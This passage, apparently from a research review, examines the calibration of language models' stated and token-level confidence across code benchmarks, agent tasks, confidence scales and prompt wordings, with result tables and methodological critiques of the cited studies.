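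On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that make heavy use of Python libraries, two of the models were more confident in programs that failed than in programs that passed. CodeLlama's average token probability was 0.956 for failing programs and 0.943 for passing ones. None of the 10% of programs it was most confident in passed, compared with 6.5% of all its programs. On two easier benchmarks, Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 17 measures of uncertainty on the finished programs, including some based on repeated samples, and none had an AUROC above 0.70.

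### Larger models

Larger models are also overconfident about work they do with tools. Kaddour and colleagues gave three of them 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires substantial changes to real software projects. After each attempt, the same model reviewed the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
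| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.37 | 0.55 |

This result shows that a larger model can't reliably find logical errors by reading code, even when the code comes from an agent built on the same model. The reviewers couldn't run the code or its tests, so the result doesn't show whether an interpreter helps.

Tool-using agents can become better calibrated by the end of a long task and still be overconfident. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked such agents for their confidence as they worked. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded, and ECE was 0.46. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.34. Both ECEs equal the difference between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents were overconfident at essentially every level of confidence.

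Higher accuracy reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested current models on questions that require them to find and use evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In one condition, its 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels.

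A search found no study that measures a large current model's ECE both with and without an interpreter, but an interpreter can greatly increase accuracy. On *MathConstraint* (2026), a set of 329 combinatorial problems, access to Python raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 66.9% to 80.9% and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's from 18.5% to 70.5%. If Claude had stated 95% confidence in every answer, with and without Python, its ECE would have fallen from about 0.77 to 0.25 only because more of its answers were correct.

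## Do smaller changes to the prompt also shift calibration error?

Small changes to a prompt can shift calibration error even when the model doesn't write code. Changing the scale for stated confidence usually moves ECE by a few hundredths. Adding worked examples, or changing what the confidence number refers to, can move it by more than the average difference between prose and code. But a prompt that lowers ECE sometimes makes confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

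### Worked examples and a request for a probability

Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, tested 12 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets (TriviaQA, SciQ, WikiQA and NQ). They used four prompts: a plain question, a question with a request for a probability, a chain-of-thought prompt, and a few-shot prompt with six example questions with answers.

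The team trained BERT, a separate and much smaller model, to read a question and a language model's answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The ECE in their main results measures the calibration of BERT's estimates, not of the language models' own confidence.

The team counted how often each prompt gave the best result across models, datasets and methods. The few-shot prompt was best 546 times, the request for a probability 227 times, the plain question 223 times and CoT 176 times. These counts cover four metrics, including the Brier score and AUROC (how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones), so they don't show which prompt had the lowest ECE.

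The detailed results for NQ are different. The table averages results across the five largest models. The BERT columns show the version that performed best overall.

| Prompt | ECE, model's answer-token probability | AUROC | ECE, BERT's estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Request for a probability | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| CoT | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
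| Few-shot | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Of the four prompts, the few-shot prompt gave BERT's estimates the highest ECE but also the highest AUROC. Among the team's own methods, the few-shot prompt had the lowest average ECE on NQ only in the versions that rescaled BERT's estimates afterward.

The models' own probabilities show the opposite pattern. Worked examples lowered their ECE from 0.42 to 0.27, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71 to 0.60. Xia and colleagues report that few-shot prompts also made the models more accurate, which may explain part of the drop in ECE.

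Asking for a probability had little effect on the answer-token probabilities of four of the five models, but Mixtral's ECE rose from 0.41 to 0.51. The probabilities the models stated were no better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.45.

The paper defines ECE with squared gaps, but its published figures can't be averages of squared gaps. Such an average can't be higher than the Brier score, because grouping answers can only cancel errors. For Gemma 2 27B with the plain question, however, ECE is 0.447 and the Brier score is 0.419. The figures must be either ordinary ECEs or square roots of the average squared gap, which are at least as high as ordinary ECEs.

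### The scale for stated confidence

Most prompts that ask for a confidence number use a scale from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compared this scale with several others in six models, using questions from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). Each prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty.

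On the standard scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

To compare scales, Dai and Wang converted every answer to a number from 0 to 1. For example, 15 on a scale from 0 to 20 and 90 on a scale from 60 to 100 both become 0.75. The table gives the average ECE over the three question sets:

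| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

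The 0–20 scale had the lowest ECE for every model, 0.02 to 0.04 below the standard scale. Accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across the scales from 0–5 to 0–100, so it can't explain the difference. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 increased ECE by 0.04 to 0.08. The models' confidence ratings clustered even more tightly near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

The models still preferred round numbers on scales with unusual limits, such as 0 to 73. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of their answers were clearly outside the range.

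Some of the apparent benefit of the 0–20 scale may come from how the answers are binned, because the models' answers cluster at only a few values. Between 10 and 20 bins, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU changes by up to about 13% according to the paper's text, but by 24% according to its table (from 0.082 to 0.102). The 0–20 scale still had the lowest ECE with 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins.

But the advantage of the 0–20 scale almost disappeared with equal-count bins. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.051 on the standard scale and 0.048 on the 0–20 scale, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.078 and 0.075. Equal-count bins handle tied values poorly, so these results are inconclusive. A measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also rose by about 5% on average on the 0–20 scale, which is some evidence of a real improvement.

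The accuracy figures are another reason for caution. The study reports 78% for GPT-5.2 on GSM8K, while Kabra and colleagues measured 84% for the much older gpt-3.5-turbo. A fault in reading or grading the answers could explain such a low score, and would also make the models look more overconfident than they are. It would affect comparisons between scales less if it applied to all of them.

### Rewording the request

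Rewording the request for confidence seems to change a model's stated confidence more than rewording the request for an answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scored how stable stated confidence was under rewording, with higher scores meaning greater stability. The average score was 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. Changing the scale or individual words had less effect than adding linguistic expressions to the prompt. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable. The scores don't measure whether calibration improved.

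Dai and Wang also tried two other wordings with GPT-5.2 on MMLU. In one, they told the model to act as a calibrated forecaster. In the other, they reversed the confidence scale so that the lowest number meant certainty. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which is meant to show how well confidence separates right from wrong answers after adjusting for difficulty. It was 0.94 with the original prompt, 0.93 with the forecaster role and 0.91 with the reversed scale. They don't report ECE for these prompts.

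Other researchers change the wording deliberately to adjust a model's confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SteerConf, a method that prompts a model for its confidence several times, with wording that ranges from cautious to confident, and combines the results. In *REHEARSE* (2025), a model first answers questions in a game that scores its stated confidence. Later prompts include a summary of its record so that the model can correct a habit such as overconfidence.

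### What does the number refer to?

A request for confidence can also be ambiguous. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another, using pairs from six published causal graphs. The models answered yes or no and stated their confidence.

The first of the five prompts gave only the variables' names and the general context, and the second added definitions. The other three used chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, five worked examples, or both. The table averages the results for the five largest models over the six graphs. ECE here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so the figures aren't comparable with ordinary ECE.

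| Prompt | Squared ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, stated confidence | Squared ECE, answer-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| With definitions | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| CoT | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Worked examples | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Worked examples and CoT | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

According to the paper, no prompt style was consistently best across models and datasets. Prompts with worked examples had the lowest average calibration error in this table, but Qwen2.5-72B's stated confidence was better calibrated with CoT. Compared with the names-only prompt, CoT greatly improved the calibration of stated confidence but worsened the calibration of answer-token probability.

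A lower ECE didn't always mean more useful confidence. For Qwen3-8B on a graph about failures in coal gasifiers, switching from a names-only prompt to a chain-of-thought prompt lowered the squared ECE of stated confidence from 0.478 to 0.051. But AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.18, so the model was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the difference in stated confidence. The first two prompts ask for the model's confidence "that A directly causes B", but the researchers treat the number as confidence in the answer. Suppose a model assigns a 5% probability to height causing intelligence and replies "No, 5%". Its confidence in that answer is 95%, but the researchers' formula records 5%. Most pairs in these graphs have no direct causal link, so this misreading could affect most of the correct answers. The misreading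 would raise ECE and push AUROC below 0.5.

The CoT prompt asks only for "Confidence (0-100%)", which a model is more likely to read as confidence in its answer. The worked examples include replies such as "No, 90%", which make that meaning clear. A model that follows the order in the CoT prompt also states its answer and confidence before writing any reasoning. The improvement with CoT is therefore weak evidence that reasoning itself helps.

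Combining the prompts gave better results than most single prompts. The researchers took each model's majority answer across the five prompts and used the share of prompts that produced it as the confidence. For the large models, this gave a squared ECE of 0.016 and an AUROC of 0.77. But with only six graphs, the improvement over stated confidence and answer-token probability was not statistically significant.

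### How do these effects compare with code?

The next table compares average changes in ECE. It omits the causal study, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The figures for worked examples may also come from squared gaps, with a square root taken afterward, so the change in ordinary ECE could be somewhat different.

| Change to the prompt | Source of confidence | ECE before | ECE after |
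|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to code, OpenAI models | Sample agreement | 0.178 | 0.069 |
| Prose to code, Llama 2 models | Sample agreement | 0.113 | 0.115 |
| 0–100 scale to 0–20 | Stated confidence | 0.128 | 0.100 |
| 0–100 scale to 60–100 | Stated confidence | 0.128 | 0.195 |
| Plain question to few-shot | Answer-token probability | 0.422 | 0.266 |

Changing to the 0–20 scale had about a quarter of the average effect that code had on the OpenAI models' ECE. On ordinary GSM8K problems, however, code lowered those models' ECE by only 0.01 to 0.02, no more than the 0–20 scale did on average. Worked examples had a larger effect than code, but ECE was much higher before they were added.

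These comparisons are rough because the studies used different models, questions and sources of confidence. Accuracy also rose with code in nearly every comparison but hardly changed between the 0–100 and 0–20 scales.

We can still use squared ECE to put limits on the effect in the causal study. Ordinary ECE is at least as high as squared ECE, because a gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed 1, and it is at most the square root of squared ECE. For Qwen3-8B on the coal gasifier graph, ordinary ECE was therefore at least 0.478 with names only and at most 0.226 with CoT. This drop of at least 0.25 is more than twice the average improvement from code in the OpenAI models, though much of it may come from a misunderstanding about what the number meant.

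Sample agreement avoids these problems with scales and wording because the model never has to output a confidence score. If a comparison of prose and code prompts used stated confidence instead, both prompts would need to ask for it in the same words and on the same scale.
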